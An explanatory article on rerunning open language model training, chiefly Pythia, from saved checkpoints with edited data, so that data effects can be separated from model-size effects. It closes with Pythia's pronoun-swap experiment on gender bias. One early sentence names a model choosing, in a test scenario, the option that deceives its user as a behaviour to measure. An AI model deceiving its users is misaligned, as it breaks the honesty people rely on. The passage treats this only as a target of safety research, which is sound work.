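# Rerunning open language model training with changed data: how data effects are separated from model size effects

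## What must be released before a training run can be rerun with different data

Researchers rerun a language model's training with changed data to find out why the model behaves as it does. They take a model whose developers published the whole training process, return to a copy saved partway through, change the text that comes next, and train again from that point. Any difference between the new model and the original, beyond what chance produces, comes from the changed text. Doing this at several model sizes separates the effect of the training text from the effect of model size, which are mixed together in finished models. The method became practical for outside researchers when *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) released a family of models built for such experiments.

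Most of the behaviors that researchers test this way bear on safety, including bias (a model expects the nurse in a story to be a woman), toxicity (insults, slurs, threats), dangerous knowledge (facts that would help someone build a biological weapon) and misaligned choices (in a test scenario, a model picks the option that deceives its user). A larger model may show more of any of these simply because it learns more of everything, or the cause may be a small share of the training documents. The remedy depends on the cause, since developers can filter documents but are unlikely to train smaller models.

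### The vocabulary of a training run

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its predictions depend on its parameters (or weights), the numbers that training adjusts. A 70M model has 70 million parameters and a 12B model has 12 billion.

At each training step, the training program takes a batch, a fixed number of text sequences, and computes the model's predictions for every token in it. The loss measures how bad those predictions were. It is the average over the batch of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. The program then computes the gradient, which describes how the loss would change with each parameter, and an algorithm called the optimizer uses it to adjust every parameter slightly to lower the loss. The learning rate scales these adjustments, and the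 learning rate schedule sets how the rate rises and falls over the run.

An optimizer also carries numbers, called the optimizer state, from one training step to the next. For Adam, which was used to train Pythia, the state is mainly two running averages for each parameter, one of recent gradients and one of their squares. A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved at a given step. A seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as the starting weights and the shuffling of the data.

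Pretraining is the long first stage of training, on hundreds of billions or trillions of tokens of general text. Some developers add midtraining (also called annealing), a short late stage on selected data in which the learning rate typically falls toward zero. These stages produce a base model, which post-training turns into an assistant. Reruns mostly concern pretraining because it uses nearly all the text.

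### The four things a rerun needs

Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, wrote the requirements down formally. Let $M_1, \dots, M_T$ be the checkpoints of a run, and let $D_t$ be the ordered tokens that the run consumed between $M_{t-1}$ and $M_t$. Someone who has $M_{t-1}$, the optimizer state that goes with it, $D_t$, and a full specification of the training procedure can train over $D_t$ again and arrive back at $M_t$. For an experiment, the researcher edits $D_t$, starts from the same $M_{t-1}$, and gets a counterfactual checkpoint $M_t^{\text{int}}$. For some measured behavior $F$, the data effect is then

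$$F(M_t^{\text{int}}) - F(M_t).$$

So a developer has to publish intermediate weights, optimizer states, the batches in order, and the code with its settings.

Without intermediate weights, a rerun has to start from step zero and repeat all of training. Training the 6.9B Pythia model took 33,500 GPU-hours, while rerunning only its last 7% takes roughly 2,300.

A missing optimizer state does subtler damage. Adam changes each parameter by

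$$-\eta\,\frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v}+\epsilon}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\hat m$ the average of recent gradients, $\hat v$ the average of their squares, and $\epsilon$ a tiny constant. If the state is empty, both averages contain only the current gradient $g$, and the fraction comes out at almost exactly 1 or −1. Every parameter therefore jumps by the full learning rate on the first step, including parameters that the original run was barely moving. With Pythia's settings the averages fill up again within a few dozen steps, but by then the weights have gone somewhere the original run never went. A control rerun (same checkpoint, original data) that starts from the same empty state takes the same jolt, so a comparison between edited and control reruns may still hold up. A comparison with the published model is on weaker ground.

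Developers tend to leave out optimizer states because the files are huge. EleutherAI, the nonprofit research group that also made Pythia, offers its 20B model at 39 GB without optimizer states and 268 GB with them, according to a copy of the GPT-NeoX documentation on Ecosyste.ms.

The order of the batches must also be released. Without it, a researcher who has every training document still can't tell which ones the model saw between two checkpoints. The edited rerun then differs from the original in both the edit and the data order, so the researcher can't tell which one changed the result. Biderman and colleagues make this point about their own bias experiment. Earlier work had suggested that data order alone can change a model's measured bias, so they could trust their comparison only because they resumed training on the same data in the same order.

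The code and settings matter because a checkpoint alone does not determine the learning rate for the rest of training. Pythia's learning rate follows a cosine curve down to a tenth of its peak. By the formula, it is about 11% of the peak when 7% of the run remains, so resuming there with the schedule reset to its peak would make the learning rate about nine times too high. The settings also include the number format. EleutherAI trained most Pythia models in one 16-bit format but had to use another for the 1B model, whose loss spiked irrecoverably late in training under the first.

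Even with all four, a rerun does not produce exactly the same numbers, because computers round the results of additions and the rounding depends on how the work is spread over the GPUs. Ai2 (the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit) produced *OLMo-2-0425-1B-early-training* in one such rerun. It wanted more frequent early checkpoints of a finished 1B model, so it trained again from the official step-0 weights for 37,000 steps. The new checkpoints are not identical to the old ones, which Ai2 attributes to non-deterministic training environments.

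*Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining*, a write-up of an attempt to repeat Pythia training on fewer GPUs, reports how far the reproduced weights were from the released ones. The original run used 64 GPUs. The reproduction used 8 or 16, and had to split each batch into 8 to 32 parts per GPU and add up the gradients. The distance between the reproduced and released weights was 2.36 with 8 parts and 3.75 with 32, and the cosine similarity was above 0.9999 in both cases. These gaps are small, but editing a few documents may also have a small effect, so it is safer to compare the edited run with a control rerun on the same machines than with the released weights.

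### Pythia as the worked example

Pythia has eight sizes: 70M, 160M, 410M, 1B, 1.4B, 2.8B, 6.9B and 12B parameters. EleutherAI trained each size twice, once on the Pile, an 825 GiB collection of English text from 22 sources, including academic papers, web pages, books, code and emails, and once on a copy of the Pile with near-duplicate documents removed. Within each version, all eight sizes trained on the same batches in the same order. Each batch contained 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, and each model trained for 143,000 steps, or about 300 billion tokens.

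Using the same batch size for every model went against the advice of the time, which was that small models need small batches. For models under 1B parameters, Biderman and colleagues used batches four to eight times the usual size and had no convergence problems. Because the batch size is uniform, an experimenter knows that step 50,000 corresponds to the same text for every model size.

Each model has 154 checkpoints: one at step 0, ten at the powers of two from 1 to 512, and one every 1,000 steps after that. The early ones are close together because a model changes fastest at the start.

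The Pythia models were trained on two versions of the Pile, one full and one deduplicated. Under Pythia's tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens), the full version has 334 billion tokens, so the standard models never reach the end of it. The deduplicated version has only 207 billion, and the models trained on it go through it about one and a half times. From around step 99,000 onward, these models train on documents they have already trained on once, so an edit to the data in that stretch changes only the second exposure. Biderman and colleagues used the deduplicated models for their own edited rerun, which swapped masculine pronouns for feminine ones near the end of training.

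EleutherAI retrained the whole Pythia suite in 2023 to remove inconsistent settings, so training is mostly consistent across sizes, but some differences remain. The peak learning rate falls from 0.001 at 70M to 0.00012 at 12B, as is normal practice. Pythia Paths, an unofficial 2026 note on the released files, reports that the configurations for 6.9B and 12B also omitted an initialization value, so the two largest models drew their starting weights differently from the rest. These differences weaken claims about why the largest models respond differently, but they don't affect a comparison between an edited and a control rerun at one size, because both use the same settings.

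Earlier model families fell short mainly on the data. Meta never made the training text of its OPT models public, so outsiders cannot reconstruct the training batches. It also released fewer than ten intermediate checkpoints, for only three of the model sizes. BLOOM, from the BigScience collaboration, came closer. Researchers could apply for access to its dataset, and the models trained mostly in a known and consistent order. But when training diverged, the BLOOM team rewound the run and skipped the offending sequences without documenting the skips. BLOOM models of different sizes therefore trained on slightly different text, and anyone replaying the batches would include passages that the original run skipped.

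### Reading back what a model trained on

A researcher can find the text Pythia-1.4B trained on between the checkpoints at steps 100,000 and 101,000 by following EleutherAI's procedure in the copy of the Pythia README at Ecosyste.ms. The researcher downloads the shuffled and tokenized Pile (hundreds of gigabytes, in 21 files for the standard version), merges the files with a script, and runs `batch_viewer.py` with a start iteration of 100,000 and an end iteration of 101,000.

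The output is an array of integers, each standing for a token. A thousand batches of 1,024 sequences make 1,024,000 rows. Each row holds 2,049 integers, one more than the sequence length, because the target for each token is the token after it. Decoding the rows with the tokenizer gives about 2.1 billion tokens of readable text.

EleutherAI joined the documents end to end, with a marker between them, and then cut the result into rows of equal length, so a row can begin in the middle of one document and end in the middle of another. If a replacement passage is longer or shorter than the original, all the text after it shifts, which unintentionally changes later batches. The simplest way to prevent this is to give the replacement the same number of tokens as the original.

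### Which open runs qualify in 2026

| Open training run | Sizes | Checkpoints | Optimizer states | Data order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | Eight, 70M to 12B | 154 per model | Public, with uneven coverage | Any batch can be rebuilt |
| Deep Ignorance baseline | 6.9B | 101 in pretraining, 11 in a late stage | Public | No order file on the model's card |
| OLMo (2024) | 1B, 7B | Many, with links | Listed as part of each checkpoint | One order file per pass over the data |
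| OLMo 2 | 1B, 7B, 13B, 32B | At least every 1,000 steps | Need checking file by file | Data files and settings with seeds |
| Olmo 3 | 7B, 32B | Yes | Need checking file by file | Data and scripts public, exact order needs checking |

According to its README, as late as March 2025 EleutherAI offered Pythia's optimizer states only for the final step, and researchers had to email for the others. EleutherAI's *Pythia-1B GPT-NeoX Checkpoints* now has all 154 steps in the original training format, with Adam's averages and the configuration file. EleutherAI's *Pythia-31M-seed7 GPT-NeoX Checkpoints* has the same for one of the extra runs with other seeds.

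Pythia Paths is more cautious about this, noting that file names and coverage still vary from model to model and that having the files does not prove that training will continue exactly. It proposes replaying one step and checking whether the loss and the resulting state match a reference. The test is easy with Pythia because the checkpoints at steps 1 and 2 are both public and are only one batch apart.

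EleutherAI built the *Deep Ignorance Model Suite*, a set of 6.9B models, to study filtering dangerous material out of pretraining data. The suite includes a baseline trained on unfiltered data, along with its optimizer states. All the models are the same size, so the suite can help researchers study data effects but not size effects.

Ai2's first OLMo models have the most complete documentation after Pythia. Each checkpoint directory listed on the 2024 version of the *OLMo* page contains separate files for the model, the optimizer and the training program's state. The page also lists files that record the order of the data, code that prints the tokens in any batch, and a command that resumes training from a given checkpoint.

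Like Pythia, OLMo 2 comes in several sizes, but its batch size differs between them. According to the checkpoint names on the later version of Ai2's *OLMo* page, the 1B run reached 4,001 billion tokens in 1,907,359 steps, the 7B run 3,896 billion in 928,646, and the 13B run 5,001 billion in 596,057, which works out to roughly 2, 4 and 8 million tokens per batch. A step at 13B covers four times as much text as a step at 1B, so a researcher who wants to make an equivalent edit at each size has to match the runs by tokens instead of steps, and even then the runs differ in total length.

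At the end of OLMo 2's training, Ai2 ran the midtraining stage several times with different data orders, then averaged the weights of those runs to make the final 7B and 13B models. To rerun that stage faithfully, a researcher would have to repeat each run and average the weights again. The 1B model is simpler to rerun because Ai2 kept only one of its three runs.

For Olmo 3, Ai2 (2025) published all of Dolma 3, its 5.9-trillion-token dataset, and *Olmo 3* (2025) names the separate pretraining and midtraining mixes and the data-processing code. Interconnects' *Olmo 3*, a post by a member of the team, lists full training data, code, intermediate checkpoints, training logs and a technical report. The list doesn't include optimizer states, but there is reason to expect them, because the checkpoint function that Ai2 documents for OLMo-core, its current training library, saves model and optimizer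 state together and can load them on a different number of GPUs. The library's README, reposted in Daily AI News' *allenai/OLMo-core*, also has official training scripts for both Olmo 3 sizes. Anyone planning a rerun would need to check the checkpoint files for optimizer states before budgeting for it.

EleutherAI's README lists three more projects that followed Pythia's example: Amber and K2-65B from LLM360, and BlackMamba from Zyphra. Each would have to pass the same check on all four items.

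Pythia spans a 170-fold range of sizes, against 32-fold for OLMo 2, and is the only run in the table with a uniform batch across so many sizes. But its models are weak. EleutherAI's *Pythia-70M* scores 25.9% on MMLU, a four-option exam where guessing earns 25%. A researcher studying dangerous knowledge has little to measure in a model this weak, and may well prefer a stronger family with looser control.

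### Whether the Pile is still available

Rerunning Pythia requires the Pile, and by June 2024 NVIDIA was telling users of its training software that the dataset was "no longer available". The entry for EleutherAI's *pile* on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models and datasets, contains a description and a loading script but no text. EleutherAI's model card for Pythia-70M still directs readers to an official website and a community mirror.

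The Pile survives as a tokenized copy, EleutherAI's *pile-standard-pythia-preshuffled*, in files of up to 30 GB. This copy is better for a rerun than the raw text. EleutherAI advises against tokenizing the Pile again, because the downloaded files guarantee the order that the Pythia models trained on. The tokens can also be converted back into text for editing. If EleutherAI or Hugging Face withdrew the copy, Pythia's checkpoints would remain public, but only people who already had the data could rerun the training.

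## How changing the data at several sizes tells the two effects apart

Rerunning training with changed data at one model size shows the effect of the change at that size, but a larger model might respond differently. Separating the effect of data from the effect of size takes at least four models: a small one and a large one trained on the original data, and the same two sizes trained on the changed data.

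### Three differences among four models

Let $Y(N, D)$ be the measured behavior of a model of size $N$ trained on data $D$. $Y$ is any number a test produces, such as the percentage of toxic replies, and $D$ is the whole ordered sequence of batches. The changed data is $D'$, and the smaller and larger model sizes are $N_1$ and $N_2$.

The data effect at size $N$ is the change in the behavior when the data change and the size stays the same:

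$$Y(N, D') - Y(N, D).$$

The size effect on data $D$ is the change in the behavior when the size changes and the data stay the same:

$$Y(N_2, D) - Y(N_1, D).$$

The interaction is the amount by which the data effect differs between the two sizes:

$$[Y(N_2, D') - Y(N_2, D)] - [Y(N_1, D') - Y(N_1, D)].$$

The following example uses invented numbers for a model's stereotype rate, the percentage of test questions on which it prefers the stereotyped answer to the alternative. A model with no preference would score 50%.

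| | Original data | Edited data | Data effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 60% | 56% | −4 points |
| Large model | 70% | 60% | −10 points |
| Size effect | +10 points | +4 points | Interaction: −6 points |

The edit lowers the rate by 4 points in the small model and by 10 in the large one, so the interaction is −10 − (−4) = −6 points. Subtracting the size effect under the original data from the size effect under the edited data gives the same −6, because both calculations combine the same four rates.

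The larger size added 10 points and the edit took 10 away, so the small original model and the large edited one are both at 60%. Someone who has only those two models may conclude that neither the size nor the edit matters. Comparisons between finished models regularly have this problem, because a developer's new model is often both larger than the old one and trained on different data.

The large model trained on the original data (70%) and the small model trained on the edited data (56%) differ by 14 points. How many of those points come from the data depends on the order of the changes. Editing the data removes 10 points if it is done before shrinking the model and 4 if it is done after, with shrinking accounting for the rest. Neither figure is more correct, and the two orders agree only when the interaction is zero. Nadkarni and colleagues avoid the question by using a weaker notion of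 cause, in which a property of the data causes a behavior if changing that property measurably changes the behavior, whether or not other causes exist.

The interaction determines whether a developer can rely on a cheaper test on a small model instead of a large one. In the invented example, a team that tried the edit only on the small model would have expected the large model to improve by 4 points, but it would have improved by 10. If the interaction had the opposite sign, the team would have expected too much improvement. The interaction is also the hardest of the three quantities to establish, because chance variation in all four scores affects it.

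EleutherAI trained every Pythia size on both the full Pile and a deduplicated copy, which gives a real table of this kind. Biderman and colleagues report scores on LAMBADA, which tests how well a model predicts the last word of a passage. The 70M model scored 18.5% when trained on the full Pile and 19.2% when trained on the deduplicated copy, and the 12B model scored 70.5% and 71.0%. The data effects are +0.7 and +0.5 points, the interaction (the difference between them) is −0.2, and the size effect on the full Pile is 52 points. Each score is uncertain by about half a point because the number of test passages is limited, so the interaction is indistinguishable from zero.

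The size step is a 168-fold increase in parameters, while the data step only removes near-duplicates, which is a mild change, so these numbers don't show that size matters a hundred times more than data. Each measured effect applies only to the particular data change or pair of sizes tested. Deduplication is also less targeted than the change made in an edited rerun, because it alters the order of the text and how often the model trains on it.

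### The interaction depends on the unit

Suppose an edit lowers the rate of some harmful behavior from 10% to 5% in a small model and from 50% to about 32% in a large one. (These numbers are invented too.) Counted in percentage points, the large model responded more than three times as strongly. Another common unit for rates is the log-odds,

$$\operatorname{logit}(p) = \log\frac{p}{1-p},$$

where $p$ is the rate and $p/(1-p)$ is the odds. In the small model the odds fall from 1:9 to 1:19, and in the large one from 1:1 to 9:19. In both cases the edit multiplies the odds by 9/19, so the change in log-odds is the same and the interaction is zero.

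| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Rate before and after | 10% → 5% | 50% → 32% |
| Change in points | −5 | −18 |
| Change in log-odds | −0.75 | −0.75 |
| New rate as a fraction of the old | 0.50 | 0.64 |

The last row reverses the result. The small model improved more relative to where it started, since its rate halved while the large model's fell to almost two thirds of its starting value. The comparison therefore depends on the scale, and *Interaction Testing in Variation Analysis* (2024), a work on causal statistics, defines the absence of interaction separately for the log of a probability and for the log-odds.

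A simulation in the textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) shows that whether two factors appear to interact can depend on the unit of measurement. The simulation generated 1,000 data points in which the effects of the two factors add exactly on a logarithmic scale. An analysis of the logged outcome found no statistically significant interaction (−0.018, with a standard error of 0.031), but an analysis of the same outcome without the logarithm did.

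Statisticians call an interaction removable if some change of scale makes it vanish. *Interpretation of interaction* (Berrington de González and Cox, 2007) illustrates the problem of choosing a scale with a study of lung cancer. Compared with people exposed to neither smoking nor asbestos, current smokers had 21.7 times the risk, people exposed to asbestos 10.2 times, and people exposed to both 43.1 times. If the two risks added, the combined figure would be 30.9, and if they multiplied, 221.3. The data were consistent with adding and far below multiplying, so they show no interaction on the additive scale and a strong negative one on the multiplicative scale. No biological knowledge favored either scale, so the choice depended on the study's purpose, which was to find out whether asbestos workers needed special help to stop smoking. The number of extra cancers matters for that question,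 so the additive scale was the right one.

The same reasoning applies to language models. A developer who wants to know how many harmful replies a filter would prevent should measure the change in percentage points. Log-odds often suit a researcher studying what the edit did inside the model. When a model chooses between two words, the log of the ratio of their probabilities equals the difference between the raw scores the model computes for them. An edit that shifts this difference equally at two model sizes therefore changes the log-odds on that question equally, whatever the starting probabilities. For a percentage calculated over many questions, the changes in log-odds are only roughly equal.

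In the stereotype example, the interaction remains when the change is measured in log-odds, which fall by 0.16 in the small model and by 0.44 in the large one. A scale that treated the step from 56% to 60% as equal to the step from 60% to 70% would remove it, but nobody has a reason to measure stereotypes that way, and Berrington de González and Cox consider an interpretable scale more important than removing the interaction. No change of scale can remove an interaction in which the edit lowers the behavior at one size and raises it at the other. Their example is a hormone therapy that was associated with a higher risk of endometrial cancer in women of normal weight and a lower risk in obese women. A reversal like that would be the strongest evidence that model size changes the effect of the data.

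Data and model size can also interact simply because small models perform poorly. Pythia-70M is barely better than guessing on MMLU, so a filter that removed every relevant document could hardly lower its score, while a stronger model's score could drop much more. Biderman and colleagues found a similar pattern in multiplication. At the end of training, with four worked examples in the prompt, accuracy was higher on the numbers that occur most often in the Pile than on the rarest ones, by 8.6 points for the 160M model and 75.6 points for the 12B model. The smaller models rarely got any answer right, so frequency could make little difference to their accuracy. This gap isn't a data effect as defined above, since nobody changed the data. Common numbers such as 10 may also be easier to multiply, and an edited rerun could check that by changing how often particular numbers appear.

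### What the same data order rules out

The Pythia models of every size train on the same documents in the same order, so a difference in behavior between two sizes can't come from a difference in their training data. An edit also replaces the same passages at the same step in every model. If the data varied between sizes, a comparison would mix the effect of size with accidental effects of the data. EleutherAI's earlier GPT-Neo models have this problem because they differ from one another in data and data order, as well as in architecture and training code. Biderman and colleagues note that people often use them as a consistent family anyway.

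Data order can still affect the results when every model sees the text in the same order. If that order happens to increase a behavior, it may do so at every size, and comparing eight models trained on it will not reveal the effect.

Other settings still change with size, chiefly the peak learning rate, which is about eight times higher at 70M than at 12B. EleutherAI had good reason to lower it for the larger models, because a rate that suits a small model can make a large one unstable. But the measured size effect then includes any effect of the learning rate. The data effect at each size doesn't have this problem, but the interaction between data and size does, because the difference in learning rate alone could make the two models respond differently to the same edited text.

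Some pairs of sizes offer a partial check. EleutherAI later added 14M and 31M models that have the same peak learning rate and the same six layers as the 70M model, according to the README copy at Ecosyste.ms. The three models differ only in width (the length of the vectors inside the model) and in how that width is divided among attention heads. Comparing them therefore isolates the effect of size, but models this small can do very little. The 6.9B and 12B models also share a learning rate.

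The 410M and 1B models are a poor pair to compare, even though they also share a learning rate. *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (Wang, Tang and Qi, 2026) compares how six Pythia sizes change during training and leaves out the 1B model. Besides its different number format, the 1B model has 16 layers, while the 410M and 1.4B models each have 24. Its public checkpoint at step 116,000 is also defective, which matters for reruns starting near that step.

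### "Size" can mean two different things

Every Pythia model was trained on 300 billion tokens, which is about 4,260 tokens per parameter for the 70M model and 25 for the 12B model, based on the exact parameter counts on EleutherAI's model card. The smallest model has been trained on far more text than it can learn from, while the largest could still benefit from more training text.

The size difference between two models depends on whether the parameter count includes the embeddings, the tables that translate between tokens and a model's internal vectors. Embeddings hold almost three quarters of the parameters in the smallest model (70M) but about 4% in the largest (12B). The largest model therefore has 168 times as many parameters as the smallest in total, but 599 times as many outside the embeddings. Biderman and colleagues recommend excluding the embeddings for most analyses.

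Pythia models at the same training step have seen the same number of tokens, but Wang and colleagues point out that this does not make their loss, compute or progress equal. The smoothed training loss of the 70M model reached its minimum near step 50,000 and that of the 160M model near step 76,000, while the 410M model was still improving near step 129,000. Consistent with this, between step 93,000 and the end of training, the LAMBADA score of the 70M model trained on the full Pile fell from 21.4% to 18.5%, while that of the 12B model rose from 68.4% to 70.5%. The size effect between them therefore grew from 47 to 52 points in the last third of training. A rerun that starts late begins after the small models have passed their best point, but while the large ones are still improving.

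Other experiments give larger models more text, including DataDecide, a grid that trains models on many data recipes at many sizes. At an illustrative 100 tokens per parameter, a 70M model would train on 7 billion tokens and a 12B model on 1.2 trillion. The "size effect" then combines the effects of a larger model and a longer training run, and "the same data" means the same mixture of sources but not the same documents. If a dangerous fact appears once per billion tokens, the small model trains on it about 7 times and the large one about 1,200 times, so filtering it out removes far more exposures from the large model's training.

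Both meanings of "size effect" are valid. Training every model on the same number of tokens isolates the effect of parameters, which suits someone asking why large models behave differently on the same text. A developer planning a bigger model usually plans to train it on more text too, so the combined effect is probably more useful for predicting how that model will behave. Comparing a size effect from one kind of experiment with one from the other is misleading, because only one of them includes the effect of additional text.

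### Pythia's first release

EleutherAI's first version of Pythia, now labeled v0, shows how training settings can accidentally differ between model sizes. The 160M, 410M and 1.4B models trained with batches of about 4 million tokens and the others with 2 million, so those three took 71,500 steps to get through the text that the others covered in 143,000. The three were not consecutive sizes, because the 1B model, which falls between 410M and 1.4B, used the smaller batch. A researcher plotting some behavior against size could have found bumps at those three sizes and looked for the cause in the number of parameters.

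The final learning rate differed too. It fell to 10% of its peak for models up to 2.8B, but to zero for the 6.9B and 12B models. By the cosine formula, the learning rate over the last 7% of training averages about 10% of the peak on the first schedule and about 0.4% on the second, so the two largest models would have taken steps some 25 times smaller relative to their peaks. A rerun that changed the data only in that last stretch would have had little effect on them, and the experimenter might have concluded that large models are less sensitive to changes in their data.

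EleutherAI retrained everything with a uniform batch and a uniform 10% floor, and replaced the public models at the end of March 2023. Biderman and colleagues report that the second round took about 272,000 GPU-hours. They had not expected the changes to alter their findings, and benchmark scores stayed the same. The unchanged scores are reassuring about the finished models, but they would not show a difference in how strongly the models respond to late edits.

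The v0 models are still available, but the checkpoint names for the three large-batch models are misleading. EleutherAI renamed these checkpoints to match the other models by number of training tokens, so the checkpoint labeled step 1,000 was saved after 500 steps.

The training software can also reintroduce differences of this kind. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) retrained Pythia-160M with the original starting weights and data order, once with version 1.0 of EleutherAI's training code and once with a newer version. The settings were nominally the same, but the learning rate reached its floor near step 115,000 in version 1.0 and kept falling until step 143,000 in the newer code, which made the summed learning rate about 6% higher in the newer run. The researchers measured how readily a model picks up a preference from number sequences written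 by another model. The original Pythia-160M got much better at this during training. The version 1.0 rerun followed a similar path, but the newer one improved much less, although all three models had the same size and training data.

Wang and colleagues say Pythia's learning rate schedule has no flat stretch at the end, which matches the published settings. Tang and colleagues ran both versions of the code and confirmed the difference from its traces in the trained weights, so their paper is better evidence of the schedule actually used. The difference is small for a rerun of the last 7% of training, which would start at roughly 10% of the peak learning rate in version 1.0 and 11% in the newer code. A rerun of the last 21% would start near the floor in version 1.0 but at about a fifth of the peak in the newer code. At each size, a control rerun on the same code keeps this difference from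 distorting the measured data effect, but running some sizes on one version and some on the other would recreate the v0 problem.

### What a rerun from a late checkpoint estimates

When an edited rerun starts partway through training, the data fall into an early part $A$, which the model has already learned from, and a remaining part $B$. The edited rerun replaces $B$ with $B'$ and measures

$$Y(N, (A, B')) - Y(N, (A, B)).$$

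This is the effect of changing the remaining data, given everything the model learned before. The effect of changing the whole dataset is

$$Y(N, (A', B')) - Y(N, (A, B)),$$

and nothing in the rerun shows what a model trained on $A'$ would have done.

The training before the data changes is usually most of the run. For their pronoun experiment, Biderman and colleagues resumed training 21 billion tokens before the end, after the models had processed about 279 billion tokens of unedited text. The learning rate is also low by then. Adam's step for each parameter is roughly proportional to the learning rate, so summing the learning rate over a stretch of training gives a crude idea of how far that stretch can move a model. The last 7% of Pythia's steps account for a little over 1% of the total, and the last 21% account for 4% to 5%.

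A late rerun may understate or overstate the effect of the whole dataset. An edit near the end of training can have more influence than the same amount of editing near the beginning, because no later text overwrites it. A 7% result therefore doesn't justify an estimate for 100% of the data, whether larger or smaller.

A small or absent effect needs the same care. If a model learned a fact or a stereotype from $A$, removing it from $B$ may change very little, even though documents like those in $B$ may still teach it. The rerun then shows only that those documents were no longer necessary for learning it.

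The interaction can also be misleading. Suppose the invented stereotype rates came from rerunning only the last 7% of training, so that the edit lowered the rate by 4 points in the small model and 10 in the large one. Suppose also that training on edited text from the beginning would give rates of 48% in the small model and 58% in the large one. Both data effects would then be −12 points, and the interaction would be zero. The large model had adapted faster to the new text and had made most of the change when training stopped. Late reruns alone can't distinguish this from a lasting difference between the sizes. Longer reruns can begin to, because a gap that comes only from the speed of adaptation should shrink as the edited stretch grows.

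## Pythia's pronoun swap near the end of training

When EleutherAI released Pythia in 2023, Biderman and colleagues also reran the end of training for four of the models, starting from late checkpoints and changing masculine pronouns to feminine ones in the remaining text. They compared the new models with the originals on two tests of gender bias. Stereotyped answers became less common at every size, and the larger models changed most.

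Researchers already knew that language models learn stereotypes from their training text and often become more biased than the text itself. Some had reduced this bias by training finished models further on balanced data. Researchers knew much less about which features of the pretraining text cause the bias. Biderman and colleagues tested one possible cause, the frequency of masculine and feminine pronouns.

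### The edit

The experiment used the 70M, 410M, 1.4B and 6.9B models that EleutherAI had trained on the deduplicated Pile. For each one, Biderman and colleagues loaded the checkpoint and optimizer state from 21 billion tokens before the end of training. They then resumed training on the same documents in the same order, but with masculine pronouns changed to feminine ones. For example, "The plumber said he had lost his keys" becomes "The plumber said she had lost her keys". For the 1.4B model, they also ran a longer version that started 63 billion tokens before the end.

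Each Pythia training step uses 2,097,152 tokens, so 21 billion tokens take about 10,000 steps and 63 billion about 30,000. The reruns therefore started near steps 133,000 and 113,000 of 143,000. Both are in the second pass over the deduplicated Pile, so the models had already trained on these documents once with the original pronouns.

Earlier researchers had swapped gendered words in both directions. *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing* (2018) proposed counterfactual data augmentation, which exchanges pairs such as "he" and "she" or "king" and "queen" and trains on both the original and swapped text. *It's All in the Name* (2019) gives the example of a sentence about a woman cleaning a kitchen. Adding the same sentence about a man to the training text cancels out the link between gender and cleaning. Pythia's edit only replaces masculine pronouns with feminine ones, so "he"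 becomes rare or disappears.

The older method also left a pronoun alone when it referred to a named person, since otherwise the text would call Elizabeth "he" and a king. It used grammatical information to decide whether "her" should become "him" or "his". Swapping from masculine to feminine is easier, because only "his" is ambiguous (it can become "her" or "hers"). Biderman and colleagues describe no rule for names or for "his", so the edited text probably contained many sentences like "My father said she was tired".

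It is also unclear how many pronouns the Pythia team changed. Their paper refers to "a majority of pronouns", while EleutherAI's model cards for the edited 70M deduped, 410M and 1.4B models say that the team replaced all masculine pronouns. Both could be true if the program was meant to catch every masculine pronoun but missed some unusual forms. The difference matters because a model that never encounters "he" for 10,000 steps can lower its loss by never predicting "he", whatever the sentence is about. If a fair number of masculine pronouns remained, using the context would still help somewhat to lower the loss.

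### What the reruns cost

Biderman and colleagues list the GPU-hours each full training run took on A100s, a common data-center GPU. Multiplying those figures by the share of steps repeated gives the approximate GPU-hours for the reruns.

| Model | Restart step | Edited text | Rerun, GPU-hours | Full training, GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 133,000 | 21B tokens | 36 | 510 |
| 410M | 133,000 | 21B tokens | 178 | 2,540 |
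| 1.4B | 133,000 | 21B tokens | 498 | 7,120 |
| 1.4B | 113,000 | 63B tokens | 1,494 | 7,120 |
| 6.9B | 133,000 | 21B tokens | 2,343 | 33,500 |
| All five | | | about 4,550 | 50,790 |

The five reruns used about 9% of the compute that five full training runs would have, and the 6.9B rerun accounts for half of that. Adding the 12B model would have taken 5,060 more GPU-hours, more than the five reruns combined, which may be why the experiment stops at 6.9B.

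### Two bias tests, adapted for Pythia

WinoBias is a set of sentences that each mention people in two occupations and use a pronoun for one of them. Its makers built it for programs that work out who a pronoun refers to, and each sentence has a stereotyped and an anti-stereotyped version. Biderman and colleagues kept only the stereotyped versions and turned them into multiple-choice questions. One question begins "The mover greeted the librarian and asked the librarian where the books were." The model then chooses whether "him" or "her" could replace "the librarian", where "her" is the stereotyped answer. Its choice is whichever word it gives the higher probability.

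The score is the share of items on which the model picks the stereotyped pronoun. A model that always does so scores 100%, and random answers score 50%. In the librarian item, the sentence gives no clue to the librarian's gender, so the model can only rely on its associations with the job and any general preference for one of the two pronouns. A score near 50% may mean that a model has no stereotypes or that it is too weak to follow the question, which is a real possibility for the 70M model.

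CrowS-Pairs consists of pairs of sentences, one more stereotyped than the other. An invented example is "She was too emotional to lead the team" and "He was too emotional to lead the team". The test compares the model's perplexity, the exponential of its average loss per token, on the two sentences. A lower perplexity means the model assigns the sentence's tokens a higher probability on average. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the more stereotyped sentence has the lower perplexity, and 50% again means no overall preference.

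Critics had questioned whether the original CrowS-Pairs measures what it should, so Biderman and colleagues used a 2022 revision. They ran only the English pairs about gender, because Pythia is an English model and the edit changed only gendered pronouns.

### The results at each size

On WinoBias, the edit lowered the share of stereotyped answers at every model size. The effect grew with size, and the 6.9B model went from favoring the stereotyped pronoun to favoring the opposite one during its rerun. On CrowS-Pairs, the edited models also scored lower than the originals at every size, most clearly among the larger models, which had started out more biased. Biderman and colleagues plot these scores over training and leave open whether the noise in the CrowS-Pairs curves comes from real fluctuations in the model's bias or from an unreliable test.

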